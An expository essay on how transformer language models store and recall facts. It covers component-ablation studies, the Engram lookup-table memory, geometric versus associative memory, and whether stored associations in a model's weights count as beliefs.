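Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for whole layers, heads and neurons that specialise in one kind of task. They compared activity on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, then disabled the components that were more active on one kind than the other. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2 per cent, while disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14 per cent and recall by 3 per cent. Disabling the same number of other components lowered both by 2 per cent.

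We would expect this pattern if a model had separate parts for recall and reasoning, but the evidence is weak. With 30 questions of each kind, a fall of 15 per cent is at most four or five answers. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the methods describe only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and deeper layers handle reasoning, yet the only layers they list as consistently specialised for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18, while those for recall range from 3 to 25.

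The questions also differ in other ways. One reasoning example includes the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, followed by a question about which continent Paris is in. The answer, Europe, is already in the prompt, so a component that copies earlier words could be mistaken for a reasoning component.

### A model with its own lookup table

Designers can also build the separation between combination and recall into a model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary transformers have no direct way to look something up and must simulate lookup with several layers of computation. In one example they cite, a model's vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents the country Wales in the first layers, a royal title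 in layers 4 and 5, and Diana only in layer 6.

Engram replaces some of this work with an actual table. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". A hash function turns each group into row numbers, and the module fetches those rows. The same tokens always lead to the same rows, whatever the rest of the text is about. The model then decides how much of the result to use. It compares the fetched content with the residual stream to compute a gate between 0 and 1,

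gate = σ(**h**·**k** / √*d*)

where **h** is the normalised residual stream, **k** is a normalised key computed from the fetched rows, *d* is their length, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rows don't fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and the model largely ignores them. In the examples the team shows, the gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also at the end of stock phrases such as "By the way".

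The team compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. One model had 72 experts per layer, while the other had 55 and used the freed weights for a table of 5.7 billion weights.

| Test | Without the table | With the table |
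|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about named entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The gain from the table was larger for reasoning than for facts, which is surprising for a memory. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees the early layers from assembling names and phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the vectors in layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those around layer 12 of the model without it. A table can't replace computation altogether, though. In smaller models, performance was best when the table got 20 to 25 per cent of the weights that are idle for any one token, and it declined when the table got much more.

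When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the finished model, scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. That conclusion is too strong, because the rest of the model had learned to rely on the table, and the researchers also warn that removing it afterwards may distort the results. If the table mainly identifies who or what a name refers to, removing it would also cut the model off from facts stored in later layers. The tiny gain on PopQA fits this possibility better than the idea of a large new store of facts.

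Engram shows that a network can learn to use a separate memory when given one, but not that an ordinary transformer keeps its facts apart from its other abilities.

### Facts arranged as a map

The experiments so far treat memory as a collection of separate associations. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that memorised facts can also organise the vectors of the things they are about. They compare two ways for a model to score the link between *u* and *v*:

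- associative: score = **k**(*u*)·**W**·**k**(*v*)
- geometric: score = **g**(*u*)·**g**(*v*)

In associative memory, the vectors **k** are arbitrary keys, and the matrix **W** contains the links. In geometric memory, the positions of the vectors **g** represent the links, so there is no separate matrix.

Three basketball players can illustrate the difference. Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen were teammates, and so were Pippen and Hakeem Olajuwon, but Jordan and Olajuwon never played for the same team. An associative memory with perpendicular keys stores these two links and gives Jordan and Olajuwon a score of 0. A geometric memory could place unit vectors for Jordan, Pippen and Olajuwon at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The dot product is then 0.87 for each pair of teammates and 0.5 for Jordan and Olajuwon. The 0.5 reflects their connection through Pippen, although no training text mentioned the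 two men together.

The experiments used abstract graphs, each with many paths of equal length leading out from a central node. The researchers trained a transformer to memorise which nodes are neighbours. For three quarters of the paths, they also trained it to output the first node when given the last. Then they tested it on the remaining paths, whose links had appeared in training only one at a time.

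With associative memory, the model would have to look up the last node's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on for up to ten steps before producing its first token. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning such a chain from the final answer alone should get exponentially harder as the chain grows. Yet the model succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100 per cent accuracy. Training had moved the vectors of nodes on the same path closer together, so the model could find the start of a path with one comparison instead of up to ten lookups.

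The same arrangement appeared when the researchers trained the model only on neighbouring pairs, so the path questions didn't cause it. The researchers also rule out some other explanations. The network was large enough to store the links associatively. On small graphs, it could do so after two training steps if the vectors were free to act as arbitrary keys, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. The geometric version also isn't much more compact for graphs like these. The researchers partly explain the arrangement in a simpler two-layer network, where training favours the broadest patterns in the graph, but they leave the question open for transformers.

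This result makes recall and combination harder to separate. In the row picture, training stores what the texts contain, and the prompt retrieves some of it. In a geometric memory, training has already combined the facts, so the model can return a relationship that was in none of the individual facts. Such a memory could also return false relationships, because closeness in the map is only approximate.

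These results don't show that models store biographies this way. The tests used abstract symbols and fairly small models, and the large graphs required training on every link in both directions, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for unconnected facts, which include most birthdays. They don't know how to tell the two kinds of storage apart inside a deep network. Language models often fail on two-step questions, which suggests that any map they have of real-world facts is far less useful than the maps in these experiments.

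### Stored associations as beliefs

Beckmann compares stored associations to standing (or dispositional) beliefs and suggests that feature recall could help locate such beliefs in a model. Most research on belief in language models has studied occurrent beliefs, which linear probes can detect in the activations, so searching the weights for beliefs would be a new approach. He leaves the details to future work.

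*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also places dispositional representations in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations, but it raises a difficulty. On some philosophical views, a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. A chat model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so even excellent evidence from a user changes only the activations. The model might then have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones, the reverse of what we would expect if stored associations were the clearest case of belief.

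This objection seems too strong to me. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting new memories, but we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs about their childhood. Developers can also change a model's weights by training it further. A defender of the comparison could say that the stored beliefs respond to evidence during training but not during use.

Getting from one association to a belief is harder. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a dispositionalist view, on which believing something means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. These may include dispositions to act, to form other mental states and, on some versions, to have conscious experiences. Someone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother could normally name her son, but GPT-4 could not. It had one of the relevant dispositions and lacked another that seems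 just as central. The retrained models that accepted both an old and a new answer as correct are a similar case, at least where only one answer can be true.

Information can also be present without being a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model may answer correctly because its internal states store information, without those states amounting to knowledge. Even in a mind that has beliefs, some representations are not beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but a link from "Jordan" to "basketball" might only reflect how often the words occur together.

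*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) defends a looser use of the word "belief", partly because strict definitions would also exclude many beliefs that real people hold. It proposes testing for properties beliefs should have, such as whether changing one belief also changes others that follow from it. A single row of weights wouldn't pass such a test by itself, since editing Jordan's team doesn't automatically change the city he plays in.

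A philosopher would also want to know how firmly a model holds a belief, and a correct answer like "basketball" doesn't show that. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open models on evidence given in the prompt, either as a list of observations or as a summary of the counts. An ideal reasoner would give a summary of 64 observations eight times the weight of a summary of 8. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave both summaries about the same weight, equivalent to a few dozen observations. Because the evidence was in the prompt, these tests don't show how a model would weigh a fact it learned in training.
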